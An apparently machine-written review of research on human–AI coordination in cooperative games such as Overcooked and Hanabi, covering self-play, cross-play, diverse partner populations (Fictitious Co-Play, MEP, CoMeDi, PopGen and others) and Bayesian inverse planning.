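# Can diverse simulated partners replace explicit models of people's mental states?

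## The problem of helping a partner one has never met

Research on human–AI coordination studies how machines work with people toward a shared goal. A household robot will mostly meet people its designers never observed, and it cannot see their goals, beliefs or habits. The two main ways to prepare a machine for such strangers are to have it practise with a wide variety of simulated partners and to give it a model of how goals and beliefs lead people to act. Researchers do not yet know whether enough practice makes the model unnecessary.

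Two cooks who have never met share a kitchen with a single narrow aisle. One is carrying an onion to the stove and the other is carrying soup away from it when they come face to face, and neither speaks. They can pass equally well if both step to their own right or both step to their own left, but if one steps right and the other steps left, they collide and the soup is delayed.

A *policy* assigns an action to every situation the cook might be in, and it can depend on what has happened so far. The cooks have a *shared reward*, since both benefit when a soup is delivered and neither benefits from the other's mistakes. Keeping right is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both partners follow it. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the highest expected reward with that partner, such as keeping right with a cook who keeps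 right. With a stranger who is equally likely to keep right or left, either fixed habit fails half the time. A cook who pauses to watch the stranger's first half-step and then matches it loses a moment but collides less, because the step is evidence of a habit the cook can't see directly.

### Overcooked, and why self-play fails there

Most experiments on the problem use a cooking game much like the one Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. It is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players move around a small grid. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever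 is in front of them.

Five kitchen layouts have become standard. Cramped Room is a small shared space where players easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for different jobs. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so the players have to agree on a direction of travel. Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a good but less obvious strategy is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

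*Self-play* is training in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. It has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. This success has a theoretical basis in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that sound self-play algorithms converge in these games to a minimax equilibrium. In a balanced game, a player who follows this equilibrium will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so an unfamiliar human's mistakes can only help the program.

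A person's mistakes help a program that is competing with them but hurt it when the two share a reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the program takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the person blunders. In the cooperative one, the program takes the branch that could give both players 8 points, but the person makes the wrong move and both get 1, the worst result available.

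Partners can fail to coordinate even when neither blunders. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Self-play settles each robot on one side at random, so a robot never crashes with its own copy but crashes half the time with robots from separate training runs. More computing power does not help, because the reward favours neither side. The Diplomacy paper makes the same point about language, noting that agents that learn from scratch to talk to each other would almost certainly not arrive at English.

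*PopGen* (2026) reports how a cook trained by self-play performed with partners that did only part of the job. With a partner that filled the pots but never started them, the cook picked up a dish about 22 times per episode and never served a soup. With partners that plated and served but never fetched an onion, it did almost nothing, putting no onions in the pot and picking up a dish about once in twenty episodes. A cook trained with the paper's own method, which uses varied training partners, put about five onions in the pot per episode with those same partners.

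### The 2019 study

Carroll and colleagues studied how much an agent gains from practising with a partner that plays like a person. They recorded pairs of people playing over the web and kept between 12 and 17 games for each layout. They used half of these games to train a human model by *behaviour cloning*, which means fitting a neural network to predict the person's next action in each recorded situation. They used the rest to train a second model, the "proxy human", which they held back as a test partner.

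They then compared three kinds of trained agent. The first learned by self-play, and the second came from a population of three agents that trained with one another. The third started in self-play and gradually switched to practising with the cloned human model, so it learned something close to a best response to that model. The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own copies, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even the cloned model and did worse than the third agent.

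Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk then played all five layouts, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model outperformed the other two in three layouts and did about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant effect (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and this agent's advantages over self-play (p = .01) and the co-trained population (p < .01) were also significant. But the researchers had removed 41 games before this analysis. Some were idle or cut short, and in many others the person was mostly getting in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would fail. On the full data, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Excluding those games was reasonable in a test of cooperation, but an agent that helps strangers will also meet uncooperative ones.

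The study also tried planning, which computes good actions by searching ahead instead of learning them. A planner with access to the proxy human's exact policy did well. A planner that used the other cloned model got stuck in loops and scored poorly, partly because every agent in that test acted deterministically. A slightly wrong model of the partner can therefore hurt performance.

These results may not show that agents need to learn about people in particular. Carroll and colleagues considered whether the cloned model helped only because it is erratic and so exposes an agent to more situations, in which case any erratic partner might have served. They thought this unlikely because the co-trained population had failed too. But that population was a poor test, because agents that train together under a shared reward tend to end up playing the same way, as Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021)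 argued in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with many separately trained partners of differing skill. It outscored practice with a cloned human model when real people played, and it used no human data in training.

### Zero-shot coordination and cross-play

Studies with people are slow and expensive. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) named the problem and introduced a cheaper test. *Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, with no further training. The paper's formal definition is narrower, in that designers who cannot confer beforehand agree only on a learning method, and their agents must then work together. The test, *cross-play*, pairs agents that were trained separately. If $J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ is the expected reward when policy $\pi_i$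 plays with policy $\pi_j$, self-play training maximises $J(\pi, \pi)$. The self-play–cross-play gap, which is the average of $J(\pi_i, \pi_i)$ minus the average of $J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ over different agents, is the usual measure of overreliance on private conventions.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if both pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play always ends on one of the nine, because 1 is more than 0.9. But two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match with probability 1/9, so they score about 0.11 points on average. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

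In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their own copies and 2.52 in cross-play with one another. Hu and colleagues' method, which trains an agent with randomly relabelled versions of itself, did much better in cross-play. It also did better with 20 members of a board game club, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 for a self-play agent. That particular self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with others that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. So although a low cross-play score is a bad sign, a high one doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

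Another concern is that agents from one team's code may resemble each other more than agents from independent teams would. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying technical details of Hu and colleagues' method in the cooperative game Yokai. Eleven of 22 variants played competently. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, so changing the random seed was a reasonable substitute for changing the programmer, at least for that method in that game.

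Overcooked turned out to be a less pure test of coordination than researchers had assumed. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each standard layout. They then repeated the training, changing only the starting states so that episodes began from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself.

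| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap | Gap after varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Two layouts hardly had a gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gaps elsewhere come mostly from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. That fits Forced Coordination very well. It fits Coordination Ring less well, since players there have to agree on a direction and more than half of the gap remains. Still, the finding makes the less interesting explanation of the 2019 results plausible again, that an agent can improve in Overcooked by handling unfamiliar situations better, without learning anything about its partner.

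### Two ways to prepare for a stranger

People seem to use *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them. In a kitchen example from Carroll and colleagues, one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The efficient plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the machine serves the soup, but the person is walking toward the plates. A machine with theory of mind infers that she means to serve the soup herself, so it fetches the onion. A machine that assumes she will follow the efficient plan keeps heading for a plate.

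One approach tries to produce this behaviour through practice. Designers build a *partner population*, a set of simulated partners with different habits and skill levels, and train the assisting agent to earn as much reward as it can across all of them. Nobody tells the agent what a goal or a belief is. If partners differ in ways that matter, and the agent has a memory of the current game, then adjusting to early signs of who it is playing with will earn it more reward, and it may learn to do so during training. This is *implicit partner modelling*, in which a trained network uses its memory to adapt to a partner without stated hypotheses. The approach relies on a real person resembling something in the population closely enough. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination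 in Overcooked, almost all of them about covering the space of possible partners in a kitchen the agent already knows.

The other approach gives the agent an *explicit partner model*, which is a stated set of possible goals, beliefs or intentions, with a rule for how each produces actions. The agent watches what the partner does, works out which of the possibilities would make those actions sensible (inverse planning), and chooses its own action accordingly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built agents of this kind for Overcooked-style kitchens. The agents infer which part of the recipe each cook is working on and need no earlier practice with partners, but a designer must be able to list the parts of the recipe in advance. Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, regard this as a serious limit, because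 new considerations keep turning up in a long collaboration. How to extend formal models of theory of mind to such settings is an open question.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that varied partners can substitute for an explicit model may mean that the trained agent reaches the same team score. Most of the evidence is about this, but much of it compares trained agents with other trained agents. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six kinds of trained network, and the one trained with both varied partners and varied kitchens scored highest. Wang and colleagues compared their agents with simpler planners, and their human participants watched games and judged the cooks' intentions instead of playing. Neither study compares training with varied partners to using an explicit model. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* compares learning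 with explicit inference in a hunting game where players had to settle on one target. People and a Bayesian model kept team performance high, and agents that learned from a shared reward did not. This result is stronger evidence against shared reward alone than against varied partners. Scores also miss things a partner would notice, which is why *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counted collisions per delivery in games with 40 people.

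A stronger claim is that training produces the same inference inside the agent. Researchers cannot establish this from scores alone, because an agent may score well by playing in a way that works with any partner. They have to examine the agent's internal state or vary the partner while holding the situation fixed. Zhang and colleagues did both. A simple classifier could tell from their agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted differently with weak and strong partners in the same kitchen situation. This suggests that it does infer something about its partner, but by their own account the network represents broad skill and not a particular partner's detailed intentions, such as going for the plates.

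The claim may also be that a trained agent can serve the *same uses* as an explicit model. An explicit model holds its conclusions in readable form, such as that the partner is probably fetching a plate and possibly an onion. A person can ask for these conclusions as an explanation and correct them if they are wrong. Neither a high score nor a successful classifier shows that a trained network allows this. Zhang and colleagues had to build their classifier from partners whose stage of training they already knew, and it detects only the trait they chose to look for. Testing the claim would require people to try to understand and correct an agent's mistake. An explicit model could also fail that test if its list of possible goals leaves out what the person wants.

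## How a population of simulated partners is built and used

Training with a population usually has two stages. Designers first build a set of partners and freeze them, so that the partners stop learning. They then train one new agent with those partners. The training program draws a partner at random for each episode, without telling the agent which one it drew, and the agent adjusts its policy to earn more reward. *PopGen* writes the aim of the second stage as

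$$\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_{\phi},\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ are the frozen partners, $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights of the new agent's network, and $J$ is the expected reward of a pair, as before. The solution is a best response to the population as a whole.

Agents that train together tend to settle on private conventions. Freezing the partners keeps them from doing this with the new agent. Only the new agent then adapts, as it must when it first meets a person.

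The average in the formula also determines whether adapting is worthwhile. Suppose that passing cleanly in the narrow aisle scores 1 point, a collision scores nothing, and pausing to watch the other cook reduces the score by $c$. If half the population keeps right, a fixed habit scores 0.5 on average and watching scores $1-c$, so watching is better whenever $c$ is below 0.5. If nine partners in ten keep right, always keeping right scores 0.9, and watching is better only when $c$ is below 0.1. Training on the second population could easily produce a *static generalist*, a policy that does tolerably with every partner by ignoring the differences between them. The varied partners in a population must therefore be common enough, and different enough in what they need, to make their differences worth noticing.

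### Fictitious Co-Play

The simplest well-tested version of the recipe is Fictitious Co-Play, by Strouse and colleagues. They train 32 agents in self-play. The agents differ only in the random seed that sets their initial network weights. Each agent trains for a billion steps, and the program saves a copy of it, called a *checkpoint*, every ten million steps.

The researchers keep three of each agent's hundred checkpoints: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose reward is closest to half the final reward. That gives 96 frozen partners. A new agent then trains with partners drawn uniformly from this set. The new agent's network includes a long short-term memory, a component that carries information from one time step to the next, so the agent can in principle use what its partner did earlier in the game.

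The different random seeds are meant to produce agents with different conventions. In Coordination Ring, for example, some of the 32 agents may settle on walking clockwise and others anticlockwise, so the new agent should meet both kinds.

The checkpoints supply partners with different levels of skill. A half-trained cook delivers some soups but wastes a lot of time, and an untrained one presses buttons at random. An agent that practises with them learns to work around a partner who stands in the way or leaves a job undone. These weaker partners require no extra training, because training the strong ones already produces them.

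Strouse and colleagues removed the checkpoints to test their value. They also varied the partners' network designs, with half of the partners lacking a memory and half having much narrower networks. The scores are average deliveries per 540-step episode.

| Test partner | Three checkpoints | Final checkpoint only | Three checkpoints, varied networks | Final checkpoint only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
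| Proxy human | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, deliveries with the proxy human fell by more than half. Varying the networks recovered some of that loss but brought no improvement when the checkpoints were included.

A second experiment varied the number of self-play agents. Deliveries with the proxy human rose from 8.4 with four agents to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off (10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128). Four agents with three checkpoints each make only 12 partners, yet training with them gave 8.4 deliveries, compared with 4.7 in the table for training with 32 fully trained partners. On this test, at least, variety in skill helped much more than additional seeds.

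The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents and said after every two games which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a co-trained population or with a cloned human model (p < 0.001 for each). The version without earlier checkpoints again did significantly worse. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with a cloned human was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

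It is harder to tell how much of this success came from adapting to the individual. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. It also used the two cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. But an agent with a fixed habit of using both pots would produce the same figure. People also adapt to their partners. One participant said it was efficient when a partner picked a role and stuck with it, because that left the other role free. In a team like that, the person infers the partner's role and adapts to it.

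### Paying partners to behave differently

Fictitious Co-Play gets only the variety that its seeds happen to produce. When *PopGen* built populations this way, most of the agents specialized in fetching onions, so a cook trained with them seldom needed to fetch one and did not learn to. Other methods create variety on purpose. Some give partners random preferences, some sample partners from a generative model of play, and some train across many kitchens. Three influential methods add a term to the partners' training that rewards them for being different, and each measures difference in its own way.

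Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare partners by the whole games they produce. A *trajectory* is the complete sequence of situations and actions in a game. Their method, TrajeDi, trains $n$ partners and a common best response (BR) at the same time, and it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big]+J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR})+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_{\gamma}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

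The first terms reward the partners for playing well with their own copies and with the best response. The last term rewards diversity, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. When $\gamma=1$, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far several probability distributions differ. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) explains it as a difference between two entropies, where the entropy $\mathcal H$ of a distribution measures how unpredictable it is. If $P_i$ is the distribution of trajectories that partner $i$ produces, then

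$$\mathrm{JSD}=\mathcal H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i\Big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal H(P_i)$$

If one cook in Coordination Ring always walks clockwise and another always walks anticlockwise, the direction of a cook picked at random is uncertain by one bit. Each cook alone is perfectly predictable, so the pair's diversity is one bit. If both cooks instead toss a coin to choose a direction, the direction of a cook picked at random is still uncertain by one bit, but so is the direction of each cook alone, and the pair's diversity is zero.

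Comparing whole games treats two cooks as different even if they differ in only one unimportant step out of hundreds. The parameter $\gamma$ is meant to limit this by giving less weight to actions that are further apart in time. Setting $\gamma=0$ compares individual actions, and intermediate values compare stretches of play.

Lupu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two players each pick one of ten options without seeing the other's choice. Ten combinations earn the full point, and two of them differ only in the first player's choice. Two partners who use those combinations behave differently, but a single best response can score fully with both. TrajeDi reliably found this solution in 50 training runs. Agents trained alone, and best responses to populations trained without the diversity term, scored only slightly better than chance in cross-play.

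This example also shows a limit of the method. Because TrajeDi trains the best response alongside the partners, it favours partners that one agent can easily work with. This works very well when separate teams use the same method and want their agents to match. But a person may follow one of the other eight combinations, and no partner in the population would have prepared the agent for that.

In Hanabi, the gain was small because scores were already near the maximum. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper under the same title, started from agents trained with Hu and colleagues' relabelling method. The best response to a diverse pool averaged 24.09 out of 25 in cross-play, compared with 23.66 without the diversity term. Researchers still build on TrajeDi. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains several TrajeDi populations, each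 with different intermediate rewards, and chooses every action by a vote among their best responses.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use a measure that is cheaper to compute. Their method, MEP, looks at one situation $s$ at a time and averages the partners' action probabilities:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

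The *population entropy* is the entropy of this average, $\mathcal H(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s))$. To raise it, MEP trains each partner on the reward $R(s,a)-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$, where $R$ is the ordinary reward. An action the population takes 80% of the time earns a bonus of about $0.2\alpha$, and one it takes 5% of the time earns about $3\alpha$. Training therefore pushes each partner toward actions the others rarely take, unless those actions would lose too many soups.

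For a single situation, TrajeDi's formula can be rearranged so that population entropy equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus the average entropy of the individual partners. So MEP, unlike TrajeDi, rewards a partner's own randomness. The two coin-tossing cooks would count as diverse under MEP, although they are identical. Zhao and colleagues saw random behaviour in their population, including a cook that dropped an onion in a random spot. This randomness may help an agent cope with people's mistakes, but it is not the same as exposure to different strategies.

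MEP also changes the second stage. An agent that maximises its average score may concentrate on easy partners and neglect difficult ones, since the easy ones offer more reward. MEP therefore ranks the partners from easiest (rank 1) to hardest (rank $n$) by the agent's current score with them, and draws partner $i$ with probability

$$p(\pi_i)=\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i^{\,k}}{\sum_{j}\mathrm{rank}_j^{\,k}}$$

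With three partners and $k=1$, the hardest partner appears in half of the games and the easiest in a sixth. With $k=0$, all three appear equally often, which restores the plain average. As $k$ grows, training approaches the goal of maximising the score with the worst partner. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's lowest score in training then limits how badly it can do with a given person. This holds if some partner in the population acts almost exactly like that person, which is hard to ensure.

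When paired with a proxy human, MEP scored higher than TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens. With real people recruited through Mechanical Turk, it scored highest on average and about as well as pairs of people. In Coordination Ring, the MEP agent delivered soup in either direction depending on where the person stood. But this comparison used a version of Fictitious Co-Play with ten self-play agents instead of 32, and Strouse and colleagues' own figures suggest that the reduction hurts performance. All the population methods compared, including MEP, also used early, middle and final checkpoints, so the result supports adding a diversity bonus to the checkpoints but doesn't support replacing them with one.

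### Paying partners to be incompatible

TrajeDi and MEP can count two cooks as diverse when they take different routes to the same pot, even if they need the same things from a partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) proposes the more practical test of swapping the partners and checking whether the score drops. If it doesn't, the difference was irrelevant to the task.

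Their method, CoMeDi, builds a population one convention at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. Each later convention $\pi_n$ trains to maximise

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\lambda J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with it. The first term rewards good play with its own copy and the second penalises good cross-play. The third term is a safeguard.

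A small game shows what the second term adds. Two players who cannot see each other's moves each choose left or right three times. Random players earn a prize $S$ a quarter of the time, because it depends only on the first player's first move and the second player's last move. They earn another prize, $G$, once in 64 games, because it requires one exact combination of all six moves. A method that rewards different actions can fill its population with conventions that all earn $S$ and differ only in the moves that don't matter, and in Sarkar and colleagues' tests it nearly always did. Under CoMeDi with $\alpha=1$, any second convention that earns $S$ also earns $S$ in cross-play with the first, so its total is zero. The convention that earns $G$ keeps its full value, and CoMeDi found it consistently.

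The penalty on cross-play has the unwanted effect of encouraging sabotage. It reverses the reward whenever the partner is not a copy, so a policy can increase its reward by identifying its partner and deliberately playing badly with anyone else. A "handshake" is enough to identify the partner. For example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, and its copy has learned to pick it up. If the plate stays there, the partner must be someone else, and the cook stops working.

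Sabotage of this kind barely lowers the policy's self-play score, because its copy always completes the handshake and the sabotage never begins. It also makes two nearly identical strategies look incompatible. Such partners are almost useless to the assisting agent, since real people don't stop cooking because someone failed to move a plate. Sarkar and colleagues trace the problem to a factor missing from the penalty. Adding a convention to the population helps in proportion to the loss in cross-play multiplied by the chance of meeting someone who plays that way. The penalty leaves out this chance, which nobody knows, though it is close to zero for a saboteur.

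*Mixed-play* guards against sabotage. For a random number of steps, the program picks each player's actions from either the new convention or the old one. It then switches without notice to the new convention playing with its own copy, and only this second part counts toward the reward. A plate that nobody picked up may now be the start of a normal, high-reward game, so sabotaging the game would lower the new convention's reward.

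Sarkar and colleagues tested the safeguard in a two-player game on a line of five positions. Each player makes two moves, and the players score by landing on the same position. The best possible score is 2, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty.

| Weight of mixed-play ($\lambda$) | Self-play score | Cross-play score with the first convention | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Perfect cross-play games |
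|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without the safeguard, the second convention was highly incompatible with the first, but this was partly because a player would jump off the line. With too much of the safeguard, the second convention began to resemble the first. A setting of 0.5 produced a perfect convention that was properly different from the first, but finding that setting required a search.

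The safeguard hides the signal that triggers sabotage but doesn't remove the incentive for it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a game in which players choose only once, at the same time, so no handshake is possible. According to the paper's analysis, CoMeDi still selects choices that hurt an agent's other partners without helping it play with a copy of itself. The paper's alternative allows a lower cross-play score only where this improves self-play.

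Sarkar and colleagues used their method, CoMeDi, to generate eight conventions for playing Overcooked, then trained an agent through a mixture of self-play and imitation of all eight. Twenty-five people played with the agent. In the Coordination Ring layout, their teams scored an average of 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version of CoMeDi without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that rewards different actions and 2.08 for self-play. Teams with an expert human partner averaged 3.25, significantly less than teams with the CoMeDi agent (p = 0.045).

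These results do not show that the agent was inferring people's conventions. It chose its actions from what it could see at that moment, and Sarkar and colleagues leave the use of past interactions to future work. That view included where the partner was and what the partner was carrying, so the agent could react to people without learning about them over the course of the game. The agent was also better at the task itself. Paired with its own copy, it delivered 5.36 dishes in this kitchen, compared with 3.47 for the self-play agent. When the researchers classified the situations that came up with people, 20 of the 25 players matched the first convention, the one from ordinary self-play, more often than any other, but no player followed one convention throughout. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that much of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations.

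### Newer ways to generate partners

Real people have played with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, TrajeDi, MEP and CoMeDi, but the three newer methods below have been tested only with simulated partners.

In *Scalable Population Training for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) aim to make populations larger. Their method, ScaPT, represents all the partners with one neural network. The partners share most of the network, but each has its own small output module. To keep the partners different, ScaPT raises the *mutual information* between the action and the module that chose it, given the history of the game. This measures how much an action reveals about which partner took it. If all modules are equally likely, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence again, applied to single actions. When Hui and colleagues removed the mutual information term in two-player Hanabi, the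 partners soon all acted alike, and the main agent did worse with new partners.

ScaPT's developers tested population size in five-player Hanabi, using 40 agents trained with ordinary self-play methods as unfamiliar partners. ScaPT averaged 6.18 points with two simulated partners, 11.35 with five and 11.39 with eight, but only 9.10 with fifteen. TrajeDi and MEP, run on the same shared network, also scored lower with fifteen than with eight. Strouse and colleagues saw no such decline in Overcooked, even with 128 agents, but their partners had separate networks. Modules that share one network may have only a limited number of sensible ways to differ. In two-player Hanabi with five partners each, ScaPT and MEP scored almost the same (15.95 and 15.64), which suggests that ScaPT's main contribution is making larger populations practical to train.

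*PopGen* uses a large language model to create varied partners. Given a description of the game, the model proposes many ways a player might behave, such as specialising in bringing onions to the pot, and selects the best proposals. For each one, it writes a short program that plays the game in that style. A second model judges from the program's play whether it follows the proposed behaviour, and a third suggests corrections. This cycle repeats until the program follows the proposal closely enough or the attempts run out. The assisting agent then trains with the finished programs, using MEP's scheme for favouring difficult partners.

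The researchers tested the resulting agents in four games with hand-scripted partners that they had kept hidden from the language models. PopGen's agents had the highest average reward in all four, though in two of them, including Overcooked, the results overlapped with CoMeDi's. PopGen's agents also did better than the other methods' agents when each was paired with its least compatible partner. In Overcooked, this worst-case reward averaged 31.2 for PopGen, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi, 2.3 for MEP and zero for Fictitious Co-Play. But PopGen's figure had a standard deviation of 44.6 between runs, so a designer couldn't rely on a single run to achieve it.

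The experiment on population size was better controlled, because every population had eight places and the researchers changed only how many distinct behaviours filled them. With one or two behaviours, every trained cook failed completely with at least one test partner. From three onward, the worst-case reward rose sharply, and the average levelled off after four. A kitchen has only a few jobs to divide, so a few well-chosen roles can cover most of them. The scripted test partners also differ by role, which favours a method that generates roles, but people may differ in ways that don't fit neatly into roles.

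PopGen's population of simulated partners shares some structure with an explicit partner model. Its list of written behaviours resembles the model's stated set of possibilities, and each program works as a rule for turning one of those behaviours into actions. But the assisting agent never sees the list and only practises with the partners.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build simulated partners from human limitations instead of strategies. They argue that half-trained networks and people play badly for largely different reasons. Their partners train fully, but with slow reactions and imprecise perception. Each partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to act, and then pauses for 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can act again. It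 also fails to notice small changes in speed and angle. Every partner has its own delays and thresholds, drawn from ranges based mostly on published measurements of people.

The task is a version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, in which the agent controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters. To check whether the partners were realistic, the researchers had 20 people fly the craft alone and compared their play with the simulated pilots' on 22 features. The constraints made the pilots considerably more human-like, though not in every respect. On a combined measure, the distance from people was 4.12 for constrained pilots and 7.41 for unconstrained ones, compared with 1.19 between two random halves of the human group. People pressed the side thrusters about 0.9 times per second, constrained pilots 1.6 times and unconstrained pilots 6.1 times. But people took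 about twice as long as either kind of pilot to correct a tilt, and the constrained pilots spent less time idle than people did.

Training with realistic partners has not yet produced a better teammate. The agent trained with constrained partners scored about the same as one trained with Fictitious Co-Play when they played with simulated partners from methods that neither had trained on. The first agent scored higher with partners from other methods than with new constrained partners (266.6 against 203.4), while the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored lower with partners from other methods than with new Fictitious Co-Play partners (232.6 against 280.1). Simmons and colleagues caution that this comparison favors their method, because constrained partners are the hardest for every agent to play with, and a low initial score is easier to improve on. They plan to have 100 people play with all four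 types of agent they trained, which will also test whether the rankings from cross-play stay the same with human partners.

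## How an agent infers what a partner intends

Every simulated partner is a rule that turns a habit, a skill level or a preference into actions. An explicit partner model uses such a rule in reverse to infer a person's goals or beliefs from their actions. Cognitive scientists developed this method to explain how people understand one another, and engineers then built it into cooperative agents.

### Inverse planning

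A woman walking down a street pauses, turns and starts running the other way. An onlooker might conclude that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she stopped to post a letter and is now hurrying to her next errand. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this scene to introduce its account of how people make such guesses. The account starts from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the expectation that people will choose efficient ways to get what they want, given what they believe. Inverse planning uses this principle to infer people's goals and beliefs from their actions.

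Suppose an observer has a list of possible goals and has seen actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ in situations $s_1,\dots,s_T$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal $g$:

$$P(g\mid a_{1:T},s_{1:T})\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,g)$$

The *prior* $P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. The product is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions. The sign $\propto$ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to one.

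The likelihood needs a rule for how goals produce actions. The usual choice is

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then continuing toward goal $g$. In a maze, this is higher for steps that leave a shorter way to go. Working out $Q$ means solving the planning problem for each goal on the list, which is the expensive part of the method. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ says how reliably the person picks the better action. At zero, all actions are equally likely whatever the goal, so watching them reveals nothing. At very high values, the person almost never makes a mistake.

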